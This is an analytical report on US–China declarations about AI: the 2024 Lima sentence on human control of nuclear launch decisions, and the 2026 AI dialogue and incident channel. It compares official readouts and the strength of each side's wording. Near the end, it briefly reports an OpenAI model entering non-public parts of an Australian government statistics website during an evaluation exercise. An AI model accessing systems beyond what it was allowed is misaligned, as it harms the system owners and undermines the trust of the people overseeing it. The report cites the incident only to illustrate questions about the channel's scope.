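# Mirrored US–China declarations on AI: what they commit each side to, and whether they could become conditional obligations

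## What is a mirrored declaration, and how is one made?

A mirrored declaration is a commitment that two governments both announce, in one joint text or two separate ones, without either making its promise depend on the other's. The United States and China have made several about artificial intelligence (AI) since 2024. The best known followed a meeting between President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. Each government then published a sentence on the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2026, with Donald Trump as president, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a direct line for warning each other of a serious AI incident (the incident channel). That November, Trump's treasury secretary described a further understanding about keeping humans in military decisions.

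Governments make such declarations on many subjects, from climate to narcotics, and usually conclude them faster than treaties. How much a declaration commits a government to depends heavily on its form and exact verb, but news headlines often reduce both to "agreed".

### Forms of declaration

The most formal version is a joint statement, a single text that officials from both sides negotiate line by line and both governments publish, sometimes with signatures. The three US–China joint communiqués of 1972, 1979 and 1982 are examples, and both governments still cite them. With a joint text, the two sides have only one version to argue about, and neither can quietly drop a sentence from it. The drawback is that negotiators have to resolve each disagreement, hide it with vague wording, or print each side's position separately, as they did in 1972.

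Negotiators can also agree on a single sentence and let each government write the rest of its own readout, a published summary of the meeting that the other side does not sign. The agreed sentence then appears in both readouts. The US and China did this in Lima. Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the leaders had agreed on the nuclear point and that it "will be reflected in the readout", according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* prints both texts, which have little in common beyond a few shared passages. The Chinese readout is mostly Xi's lessons from four years of relations, with a long warning on Taiwan. In the American readout, Biden condemns North Korean troop deployments to Russia and complains about Chinese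 cyberattacks.

Paired fact sheets list results rather than summarize a conversation, so they are easier to compare item by item. After Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House published the US list as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). A day later Xinhua, China's state news agency, published the Chinese list as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The AI items match almost word for word, as the side-by-side quotations in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show. The most visible difference is that the American text uses "super intelligence" (SI), the Trump administration's term for what China's texts call AI.

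Finally, two governments can make separate national statements that happen to agree, without negotiating. The United States had its own statement on nuclear weapons and AI well before Lima. Its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Defense Department's periodic statement of nuclear policy, committed the country to keeping a "human in the loop", and the United States made a similar commitment with Britain and France. China had not matched it. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* recounts how Biden's officials tried and failed to get China's agreement at the November 2023 summit. That same month, they removed a similar clause from a multi-country declaration on military AI so that it would not deter other states from endorsing the rest. A purely national statement is the easiest kind to revise, because a government can change it without going back on anything it told the other side.

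### Who writes the text

Most of the work happens before the leaders meet. Rush Doshi, who prepared several of Biden's calls and summits with Xi, described the process to Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, in *Trump, Xi, and the Making of a Presidential Phone Call*. Staff on both sides negotiate the timing and topics, sometimes for months, and prefer to have the results "as baked as possible" before the leaders speak. The September 2026 outcomes fit this pattern. Two days before the state visit began, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that American and Chinese teams had already discussed AI during economic and trade consultations. The Lima sentence took more than a year to negotiate, according to *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026).

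The readout is a press release. *Conflicting White House accounts of first Trump-Zelensky call as unclassified transcript released* (2019), an Associated Press investigation published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, drew on seven current and former US officials to explain how White House staff produced readouts in Trump's first term. Before the call, policy staff drafted a text setting out what they hoped the president would discuss. Media staff at the National Security Council and in the press secretary's office then released the final version, often without having listened to the call and under pressure to publish before the other country did. Someone was supposed to correct the draft after the call, but this did not always happen. According to the published summary of the call that prompted the story, Trump told Ukraine's president-elect of his commitment to help "root out corruption", but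 the word "corruption" does not appear in the rough transcript. Officials from the Obama and George W. Bush administrations said they had followed stricter practices, leaving out sensitive details but not adding things that nobody had discussed.

This is a reason for caution about readouts in general, but less so about negotiated sentences, because nobody in Kyiv had bargained over the corruption line. When two governments have negotiated a sentence and each knows the other will publish it, the other side will complain if a staffer changes it. The negotiated sentence is therefore decent evidence of what both governments accepted, while the text around it is mainly evidence of what one government wanted on the record.

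### Why officials bargain over words, and leave some out

A one-word difference between two governments' statements can change what each has promised. After Trump and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, spoke in March 2025, the White House announced a 30-day ceasefire on "energy and infrastructure", while the Kremlin referred to "energy infrastructure". The Belfer Center's *Readouts of Trump-Putin Call Reaffirm Divergence* notes the discrepancy. Only the American wording ruled out attacks on bridges and railways.

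The differences between US and Chinese documents are usually subtler. In *After Obama and Xi meet, their governments tell different stories*, Graham Webster, a specialist in US–China relations then at Yale, compared the two governments' documents from a 2016 summit. He points out that US officials called the presidents' earlier statements on hacking "commitments" and specified that they covered theft of intellectual property for commercial gain. Chinese officials called the same statements a "consensus" and did not mention commercial theft. The Chinese document uses "commit" or "commitment" dozens of times elsewhere, so the difference was not an accident of translation. Chinese negotiators also want both sides to adopt their phrases. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* interprets the May 2026 summit as an effort by Beijing to change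 "the vocabulary of the relationship". The phrase "strategic stability" from that summit appears in the first item of China's September list.

Each side also chooses what to leave out, often with its audience at home in mind. Semafor's *US, China readouts tell two opposing stories* noted that after the May 2026 talks, the White House said the two sides had discussed Chinese investment and Iran's nuclear programme, neither of which Chinese officials mentioned. The Chinese readout included a stark warning over Taiwan that the American one lacked. Webster suggests a more bureaucratic motive for including some items. Chinese officials may list minor projects that the leaders are unlikely to have had time to discuss, to show lower-level departments that the work still has support from the top.

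An omission is therefore poor evidence of disagreement. In Lima the two leaders also addressed military AI more broadly, and the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) has a sentence on developing it prudently. The first Chinese readout omits that sentence, but the next day a spokesperson published a second account that includes it, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). Anyone who compared only the White House readout and the first Chinese one would have concluded that China had declined to agree.

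### A ladder of commitment

Declarations differ in how much a government takes on. From the weakest undertaking to the most formal:

1. Describing a shared view: both governments hold that something is true or desirable.
2. Stating an intention: a government plans to do something, and may change its plans.
3. Promising: a government gives its word that it will do something, or refrain from it.
4. Promising on condition: a government gives its word for as long as the other side meets a stated condition.
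5. Undertaking a treaty duty: a government accepts an obligation under international law.

China's September 2026 list of outcomes has examples of the lower rungs on a single page. The two presidents "recall" that their countries were allies in the Second World War, which is a shared view. They "intend" to attend each other's summits. The two countries "agree to establish" the incident channel, which is a promise. The rung of a statement with "agree" depends on what follows the verb. The presidents also "agree that Iran should honor its commitment" on nuclear weapons, which promises no action by either side.

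The published Lima sentence is weaker than Sullivan's later account of it. Both governments published words about "the need to maintain" human control, which on a strict reading describes a shared view. Sullivan described a promise when he later told PBS's *Amanpour and Company* that the two countries had agreed to ensure "as a matter of policy" that no AI would ever get the decision. He negotiated the sentence and presumably knows what both sides understood by it, but a Chinese official who wanted the weaker reading could point to the published words.

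A conditional promise stands higher on the ladder than a plain one because it demands more of its drafters. They have to name the condition, and someone has to be able to tell whether the other government has met it. But a conditional promise is easier to get out of, since the other side's failure to meet the condition releases the government that made the promise.

### Matched and reciprocal promises

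Two governments' promises are matched when both say the same thing, and reciprocal when each owes its part because of the other's. Matched promises are easy to mistake for reciprocal ones because they also tend to appear on the same day after the same meeting. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the first government is still bound if the second breaks its promise.

Trade is the clearest example of reciprocity. *China and US agree to establish trade and investment councils* (Xu, Ji and Wu, 2026) reports that the two governments committed in principle at the May 2026 summit to match each other's tariff cuts. By September they had an arrangement for reciprocal reductions worth $30 billion. If the United States didn't make its cuts, China would have an obvious reason to hold back its own. Tariff rates are also public, so each side would know whether the other had cut them.

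Nothing similar holds for human control over nuclear weapons. Neither government stated in its sentence what follows if the other lets a machine decide to use them. The United States also cannot have made its commitment in exchange for China's, because the American commitment already existed. After the failed attempt in 2023, Lawfare observed that the United States "would not have had to 'give up' anything" in a joint pledge. A month before Lima, the Biden administration put a related prohibition into a national security memorandum, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*.

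The incident channel is useless if one side never responds, so each government's cooperation depends in practice on the other's. But the published declarations do not make this a condition, and neither government has announced that it may stop reporting incidents if the other stops.

### Why nuclear command and control came first

Nuclear command and control is the set of people, procedures and systems that detect an attack, advise leaders and carry orders to nuclear forces. It looked like the easiest place to begin. *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (Breaking Defense, 2023) quotes an expert who said before the 2023 summit that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" on keeping AI away from the weapons. Sullivan similarly said in Lima that "you need to start somewhere". He did not think anyone was about to hand over control, but he worried that two nuclear powers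 with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in the area. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that Biden and Xi found it easy to renounce something neither would have considered. The year of negotiation suggests that it was not so easy, though the difficulty seems to have come more from Chinese suspicion of American proposals than from any wish to automate a launch.

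What made the subject look easy is also what makes it narrow. Command and control covers at least three functions, and AI can enter each of them separately:

- Early warning is the detection of an attack by satellites and radar, and the judgement of whether the alarm is real. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a computer's report of incoming American missiles was false. The Irregular Warfare Center recalls the episode as the standard argument for human judgement at this stage.
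- Decision support is the work of turning incoming information into a picture of events and a set of options. Here AI is already arriving. *Make sense* is the middle stage of a US Defense Department strategy whose stages are *sense*, *make sense* and *act*, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) places AI at the heart of it. The strategy also provides for linking in nuclear command and control. Such tools have defenders: New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues that a president with only a handful of minutes might choose more carefully with one.
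- Launch is the leader's decision to use the weapons, followed by the orders that carry it out.

In the Lima sentence, which both governments published in 2024, "the decision to use nuclear weapons" covers only launch. A president could decide alone, relying on a warning that software had misjudged and choosing from options that software had drawn up, and still comply with that sentence. The older American idea of a human in the loop was broader. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* explains that it has historically included a person who checks the information from the warning systems.

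### The statements by date

The two governments agreed on formal AI talks in November 2023 and held the first round in Geneva six months later, by the chronology in Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). Their main statements since then are these:

- 16 November 2024, Lima: Biden and Xi affirm the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
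- 19 May 2026, Beijing: China's foreign ministry announces that Trump and Xi have agreed on a government dialogue on AI, as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).
- 25 and 26 September 2026, Washington and Beijing: paired lists of outcomes announce the AI dialogue and the incident channel.
- 20 November 2026, after a meeting in Shenzhen: Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reports an understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

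## What did Biden and Xi affirm in Lima in November 2024?

After the Lima meeting, both governments published a sentence saying, in the White House readout's wording, that Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." That sentence does not mention AI, and only the surrounding text connects it to AI. The sentence before it concerns the risks of AI systems. In the sentence after it, the two leaders "stressed the need to consider carefully the potential risks" of military AI and to develop the technology "in a prudent and responsible manner".

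News reports added an explicit contrast with AI that the official wording lacks. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) reports that the presidents called for human control "instead of AI". The Reuters story that ran as Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to ‘no AI control over nuclear weapons’* (2024) reports that they agreed people, not AI, should decide. Both governments almost certainly meant this, but the official wording, taken literally, also rules out an automatic launch system made of ordinary switches and software.

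### The American and Chinese texts compared

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its account of the meeting in two parts. The main readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), came first. The spokesperson's overview, which has a fuller passage on AI, followed about three and a half hours later, going by the timestamps. A dispatch from Lima by the Xinhua reporters Han and Yang contains the main readout in Chinese.

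| Text | Words introducing human control | Mentions AI risks and safety | Mentions prudence in military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House readout | "affirmed the need to maintain" | Yes | Yes |
| China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, main readout in English | "stressed the need to maintain" | No | No |
| Han and Yang, main readout in Chinese | 应维持 ("should maintain") | No | No |
| China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, spokesperson's overview | "affirmed the need to maintain" | Yes | Yes |

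The overview therefore matches the American text on every AI point. China's main readout includes the nuclear sentence but omits the clauses on AI risk and military AI.

In every version of the nuclear sentence, the leaders affirm the need for human control, not the two countries or the two sides. They are called "the two leaders", "the two Presidents" or, in Chinese, the two heads of state (两国元首). This wording matters more because Biden had about nine weeks left in office.

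None of the four texts uses "agreed" for human control. Sullivan had told reporters that the point would "be stated as an agreement in our readout", according to the White House (2024) transcript of his briefing, but the word does not appear in the readout. The Chinese drafters did use "agreed" one paragraph earlier, writing that the presidents "agreed" to strengthen macroeconomic policy coordination. The difference may only reflect drafting habit, but someone arguing that China had made no promise could cite it. The spokesperson's overview lists the nuclear sentence under "common understandings". That term is close to "consensus", which Chinese officials preferred to "commitments" when they described the earlier statements on hacking.

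In the Chinese-language text, the nuclear clause has no introductory verb of its own. It comes at the end of a long sentence that begins with what the two heads of state believe (认为) and first covers their AI dialogue, their resolutions at the United Nations and international cooperation. The clause is also grammatically ambiguous. It can mean keeping humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, or keeping to a decision that humans should control their use. The ministry's English translation has the first meaning, so the ambiguity probably matters little.

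All four versions use the verb "maintain" (维持), which implies that humans already control the decision in both countries. Neither government has to change anything to comply.

It would also be hard to show that either side had stopped complying. The sentence does not define human control, so a president who approved a machine's recommendation within seconds might satisfy it. It has no start or end date, no procedure for checking compliance, and no consequence for a government that hands the decision to a machine.

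### From a Western commitment to a shared sentence

France, the United Kingdom and the United States had stated this principle before Biden and Xi affirmed it. In *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper for a conference reviewing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the three governments promised to "maintain human control and involvement" in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on using nuclear weapons. They described this as long-standing policy.

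That commitment is stronger than the Lima sentence because "we will maintain" is a promise, whereas "the need to maintain" describes a shared view. It is also wider. The Lima sentence covers only the decision itself, while this commitment also covers the warnings and advice that reach a leader beforehand ("informing") and the orders that follow ("executing").

In June 2023 Sullivan suggested something similar for the nuclear powers as a group. Deccan Herald reported that one measure he had in mind was requiring "a human in the loop for command, control and deployment of nuclear weapons."

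Expectations of a Chinese pledge rose that November, before Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California. Patrick, Magnier and Wang, citing two sources, reported in the South China Morning Post that the presidents were "poised to pledge a ban" on AI in autonomous weapons and in the control of nuclear warheads. But Breaking Defense reported that Matt Murray, the US ambassador to the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, did not expect an agreement on AI. Tong Zhao, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told the same outlet that the two sides "may not be there yet".

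The doubters were right, as the White House announced only that the leaders had affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI through government talks. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) reported an agreement to set up those talks. Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the result modest and found the Chinese statement vaguer than the American one.

Two weeks later a journalist asked China's Ministry of National Defense about the reported deal. The spokesperson, Wu Qian, did not address it directly. In the ministry's *国防部:共同规范发展人工智能军事应用* (2023), Wu offered to work with other countries on norms that would keep the relevant weapons systems under human control forever (永远). This goes well beyond the Lima sentence in scope and duration, but Wu did not name nuclear weapons, and he was describing an aim for future talks.

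Wu also called on all countries, especially major powers, to take a "prudent and responsible" (慎重负责) attitude to military AI. The White House's Lima readout used the same two adjectives a year later. The full phrase was already in Chinese use, though American readers might take "responsible" for a US term. Washington had spent 2023 promoting a declaration on responsible military AI, and Zhao told Breaking Defense that China often resists the word as politically charged. Given the earlier Chinese use, China may have contributed the military AI sentence, or its negotiators may at least have accepted it easily. Disagreement is therefore unlikely to explain why China's main readout omitted it.

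American officials made their request in public on 2 May 2024. Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, said that the United States, Britain and France had all committed to human control, and added, "We would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation". Torode (2024), in *US official urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control*, reported for Reuters that China's defence ministry did not immediately respond.

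According to *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024), US officials had also proposed advance notice of missile launches, a crisis hotline, and measures to avoid dangerous encounters in space. They said China had given no substantive response to any of the three and had declined a second meeting on arms control.

The AI talks promised at Woodside took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, but they were a poor setting for a nuclear agreement. The White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists American delegates from the White House and the departments of State and Commerce, and Chinese delegates from the foreign ministry, four civilian agencies for technology, industry, planning and the internet, and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. It lists no defence officials from either country and does not mention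 nuclear weapons. Liang and Kuramitsu note that, the day before the talks, a US spokesperson declined to confirm that nuclear command and control would be a priority.

At the meeting, the Americans raised concerns about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American "restrictions and pressure", PBS reported. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, write that the meeting stalled. Sullivan says it produced no significant results, but that the two sides identified areas of risk that needed more work.

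In September 2024, 60 of the roughly 100 countries at a summit in Seoul on military AI endorsed a non-binding text that included a promise to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions" concerning nuclear use. China again declined to commit, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*.

Two months later Xi accepted the Lima sentence. When a reporter in Lima asked whether China's position had moved, Sullivan did not answer directly but said, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today."

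The available evidence suggests two explanations, which may both be true. One is that the Americans asked for less. The Seoul text followed the 2022 formula in using the terms "involvement" and "all actions", which the Lima sentence omits. China may have been willing to say that a person makes the final decision, but not to say anything about its warning and command systems.

The other is that the format changed. Seoul was a large conference working from a text close to the Western one, and Zhao had described Chinese diplomacy on military AI as aimed at counterbalancing American efforts to set the rules. In Lima, Xi spoke as one of two equal leaders. But the format also had a disadvantage for China. Sullivan recalls in his 2026 essay that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so a separate agreement with Washington would expose a disagreement between Beijing and Moscow.

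Sullivan gives this as one reason the talks took so long, along with general Chinese scepticism of American proposals for reducing risk. He wrote in the essay that the talks took "more than a year", but in PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S. & the AI Race* (2026) he said "nearly a year". The first figure probably includes the failed attempt before Woodside, and the second only the talks after it.

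### A first step, or what both already did?

Sullivan saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI, and he never claimed that the sentence had averted a danger. He classed it as nuclear risk reduction, meaning practices for avoiding mistakes and miscalculation, rather than arms control, which he said deals with how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them. He thought responsible nuclear powers should take more steps of this kind, but did not predict that China would.

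If nobody was about to automate a launch, the sentence may have been only a restatement. There were grounds for that view before the summit. In May 2024, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said that strict human control over nuclear weapons "seems a low bar to clear" (Keaten, 2024, *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*, Associated Press). He was arguing that the two countries should meet that bar, and he pointed out that China's military had not yet matched the American pledge.

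There was similar evidence from China that same month, when the South China Morning Post (2024) quoted an analyst named Zhao as saying that China's policy community "supports keeping humans in the loop" and favours limits on AI in nuclear weapon systems. Zhao's comment came six months before Lima, so it cannot show how Chinese experts received the sentence. But if it is accurate, Xi affirmed something that Chinese specialists already believed. Sullivan has conceded part of the point. In his January 2026 essay he wrote that with the Chinese government "there is no such thing as low-hanging fruit", but a month later he told PBS that the agreement had been "relatively low hanging fruit".

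Most commentary after the summit was more favourable, much of it because the statement was new. New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported that China had never made the statement before. GZERO Media, which had covered China's refusal in Seoul, called Lima "a big victory" for Biden. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, thought the White House readout largely repeated the previous year's, with the nuclear sentence as the one notable development.

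Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) credits the statement with reducing concern that major nuclear powers might consider automating the decision to use nuclear weapons. It adds that showing that agreement was possible may have mattered more.

The Lima statement was less new than the headlines suggested, because China's defence ministry had already said in 2023 that weapons systems should stay under human control. But in Lima, China applied the principle to nuclear weapons by name for the first time, and did so together with the United States. It had held back from a nuclear statement at Woodside and again in Seoul, and between those meetings it had given no substantive answer to three other American proposals on nuclear risk.

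The sceptics seem right about conduct. Nothing in the public record suggests that either country changed its launch procedures because of Lima, and the sentence did not require any change. Outsiders did learn that China would agree to a written statement with Washington about nuclear decisions, which it had not done a year earlier.

The "first step" reading also depends on a second step, for which the evidence is weaker. Reuters, in a report carried by VOV World, said at the time that it was unclear whether the statement would lead to further talks or action. Biden was leaving office, and when a reporter asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the agreement, he said, "No, obviously not." The two governments did not announce another dialogue on AI until May 2026, eighteen months later.

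### Has either government repeated it?

It is unclear whether either government has formally repeated the nuclear sentence since Biden left office. Just before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, Chatham House suggested that they "could reaffirm this commitment" and perhaps go further, which implies that they had not yet reaffirmed it. It also suggested that doing so would help the Non-Proliferation Treaty review then under way in New York. After the summit, China's foreign ministry announced the dialogue. In the remarks reported by The Standard, the spokesperson Guo Jiakun spoke of constructive discussions on AI and of working together on its development and governance.

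In other settings China has returned to its more general position. *中国根据联大第 79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, its submission to the United Nations on military AI, lists human-centred use among its principles. This principle holds that humans bear final responsibility and must control "relevant weapons systems" (相关武器系统), but it does not single out nuclear weapons. Wu Qian stated nearly the same position in 2023, a year before Lima.

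In February 2026, neither country joined a wider declaration at the third international summit on military AI, in A Coruña, Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. China's representative there set out its own concept of "human-centered military artificial intelligence". The understanding that Bessent described in November 2026 is about military decisions in general, so it would not repeat the Lima sentence even if both governments confirm it.

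## What did the two governments announce about AI in September 2026?

The September 2026 announcements grew out of two earlier meetings. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, and their economic negotiators met in New York a few days before Xi's state visit.

### From Beijing to New York

During the Beijing summit, Bessent gave a more specific account of the AI talks than China's foreign ministry did afterwards. Reuters reported on 14 May that the two sides would set up a protocol on best practices to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Bessent told CNBC that keeping the US lead over China in AI was "of utmost importance", and that this lead was why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails.

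Five days later China's foreign ministry confirmed that the governments would hold a dialogue, but in the remarks Xinhua reported, its spokesperson did not mention a protocol or non-state actors. Neither government mentioned them in its September AI announcement. The protocol may have become a topic for the dialogue, or officials may have dropped it. In DigiChina's forum of specialists in US–China technology relations, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the editors wrote of the "uncertain promise" of the summit's new channels.

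The first exchange on AI took place in New York on 19–20 September, when Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met for trade talks. Afterwards Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*, Associated Press). Xinhua's account of the talks referred only to issues "relating to AI". Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, added that the two sides had kept chip export controls out of the discussion and that Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal. Leaving chips aside probably made the proposal easier to discuss, since Chinese delegates had spent part of the 2024 Geneva talks objecting to American restrictions.

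On 24 September China's commerce ministry confirmed that He and Bessent, the lead officials for each side, had held a first dialogue on AI within the trade consultations. Its spokesperson said follow-up work would continue under the same mechanism, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported in English.

Trade negotiators had not led the Geneva talks. Putting them in charge helps because they meet often and are senior enough to settle things. But a tariff dispute could now interrupt the AI talks too, and neither man's usual staff specialise in AI models.

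### The paired texts

The White House posted its fact sheet late on Friday 25 September, Washington time. Xinhua's Chinese-language list was online about four and a half hours later, on Saturday afternoon in Beijing. The State Council, China's cabinet, also published an English version, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes next to the American wording.

| | White House | State Council, in English | Xinhua, in Chinese (translated) |
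|---|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed "on the establishment" of it | The two sides agree to establish it |
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue | China–US AI dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits" | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
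| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" | In November this year |
| Incidents | Agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel" | Agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel" | Agree to establish a communication channel |

The order of the two countries' names is only protocol. The difference between "established" and "agreed on the establishment" is slightly more significant, because the American wording presents the dialogue as already existing. But both governments called the November meeting the "next" one, so both seem to count the New York meeting as the first. The White House may have wanted a finished result to announce.

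The two texts use different prepositions for the timing of the meeting, so one in October would have satisfied only the American text, while one in November would have satisfied both. The difference probably doesn't matter to either side.

The White House announced that the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of AI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese list does not include this agreement and uses the ordinary Chinese word for AI (人工智能) throughout. Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), a bulletin on the AI outcome alone, also uses "AI". If Xi did accept the new term, Chinese officials evidently did not think the agreement covered their own documents.

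Trump uses "superintelligence" to mean all AI. According to The Korea Times, he has said that all US documents will use the new term because "artificial" makes the intelligence sound "fake". The word usually means a system that outperforms people at almost every intellectual task. Under that definition, an accident with a more ordinary model would count as an "AI incident" but not an "SI incident". An American official who wanted to avoid reporting such an accident could try citing the narrower meaning, but it would be a weak excuse given how Trump uses the term.

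The differences in wording are mostly stylistic, but the mismatch over the name is a reason to be careful with the sources. On the same weekend, in the same negotiated package, one government announced an agreement between the leaders that the other government's text does not reflect.

Both September texts are stronger than the Lima sentence in two ways. First, the two countries (in the Chinese version, the two sides) agreed to act, whereas in Lima the two leaders affirmed a need. A promise in a country's name is harder for the next president to dismiss as a predecessor's opinion. Second, the governments must create the incident channel, since none existed for them to "maintain". Neither government set a date for opening it.

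A week after the summit, Axios published *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026), based on an interview with Bessent. The headline suggests that the United States had yet to propose a design to China, and that the leaders had approved the idea of a channel before officials had worked out what it would be.

### What each side wants from the dialogue

The phrase "risks and benefits" could cover two different conversations. On 28 September, China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*). Its foreign ministry had also spoken in May of improving AI governance. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and also rejected any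 "globalist scheme of control" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

The positions are compatible for now, because a dialogue between two governments isn't global governance. They would clash if China proposed taking the results to the United Nations, or if the talks moved from exchanging views to limiting what companies may build. Trump said at the September summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

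Bessent gave the fullest account of the American agenda on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. He listed three pieces of work:

- The two sides would exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release.
- They would also exchange best practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology".
- They would set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

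Of these, the two sides had agreed to establish only the channel. Bessent said that "we also expect" the exchanges on testing and human judgment, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which carried the Reuters report. An expectation that depends on what the other government will do is weaker than even a stated intention. Exchanging best practices would also not oblige anyone to adopt them, so a company could release an untested model after such an exchange without either government having broken its word.

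China's public summary did not list the testing or human-judgment items, and Chinese coverage of the speech left them out too. *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), published by Xinhua, included Bessent's remarks that the dialogue would guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, but none of the three pieces of work. These omissions aren't evidence that China had rejected the agenda, because the report covers the whole gala in a few paragraphs and Chinese officials may have preferred not to confirm topics before a meeting. But as of 10 November the agenda was American, and nobody could hold China to it.

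Bessent did not oversell it. He told the audience that "we should harbor no illusions about the differences" between the two countries.

### What a working incident channel needs

An incident channel needs at least three things to get a warning quickly enough from the people who notice a problem in one country to the people who can act on it in the other.

The first is an office at each end, with someone on duty who has the authority to pass a message up. This is harder for AI than for a military hotline because private companies run most of the models. If an American company's model breaks into a Chinese network, the company has to notice, tell its own government, and persuade an official to use the channel before Beijing hears anything. A Chinese company would have to do the same if its model broke into an American network.

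Officials also need a threshold for deciding which incidents to report. If it is too low, the channel fills with routine security problems and people stop reading the messages. Setting it too high means the first message arrives during a crisis, when the other side is least likely to believe it.

Finally, the receiving government has to reply, at a minimum to confirm that someone responsible has read the message. Without a reply, the sender cannot tell whether the other side has understood that an event was an accident, is preparing to retaliate, or has not seen the message.

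Neither government has published who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. Berkowitz (2026) made a similar point on the day of the announcement in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The governments may have settled some of this privately, although Brown's story makes it less likely that they did so in the first week.

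American officials have also described the channel's scope in at least three ways. In New York, Bessent proposed notices about incidents that could affect national security. In the fact sheet, the scope is simply "SI incidents". In November, Bessent spoke of each nation promptly alerting the other to serious incidents involving its own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

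The same incident can fit one of these descriptions but not another. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for Medicare statistics. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no evidence of access to records tied to individual patients. If the website had been Chinese, the incident would have fallen under Bessent's November description, provided officials thought it serious, because the model was American. Whether it affected national security is debatable, since the model reached a statistics service, but a Chinese official who discovered the intrusion before receiving any warning might well think that it did.

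Open-weight models are a harder case because anyone can download and run them without the developer's involvement. If criminals in a third country used a Chinese open-weight model to attack American hospitals, the incident would affect American security, but it is unclear whether China would regard the model as one of "its" models or would know about the attack before the United States did.

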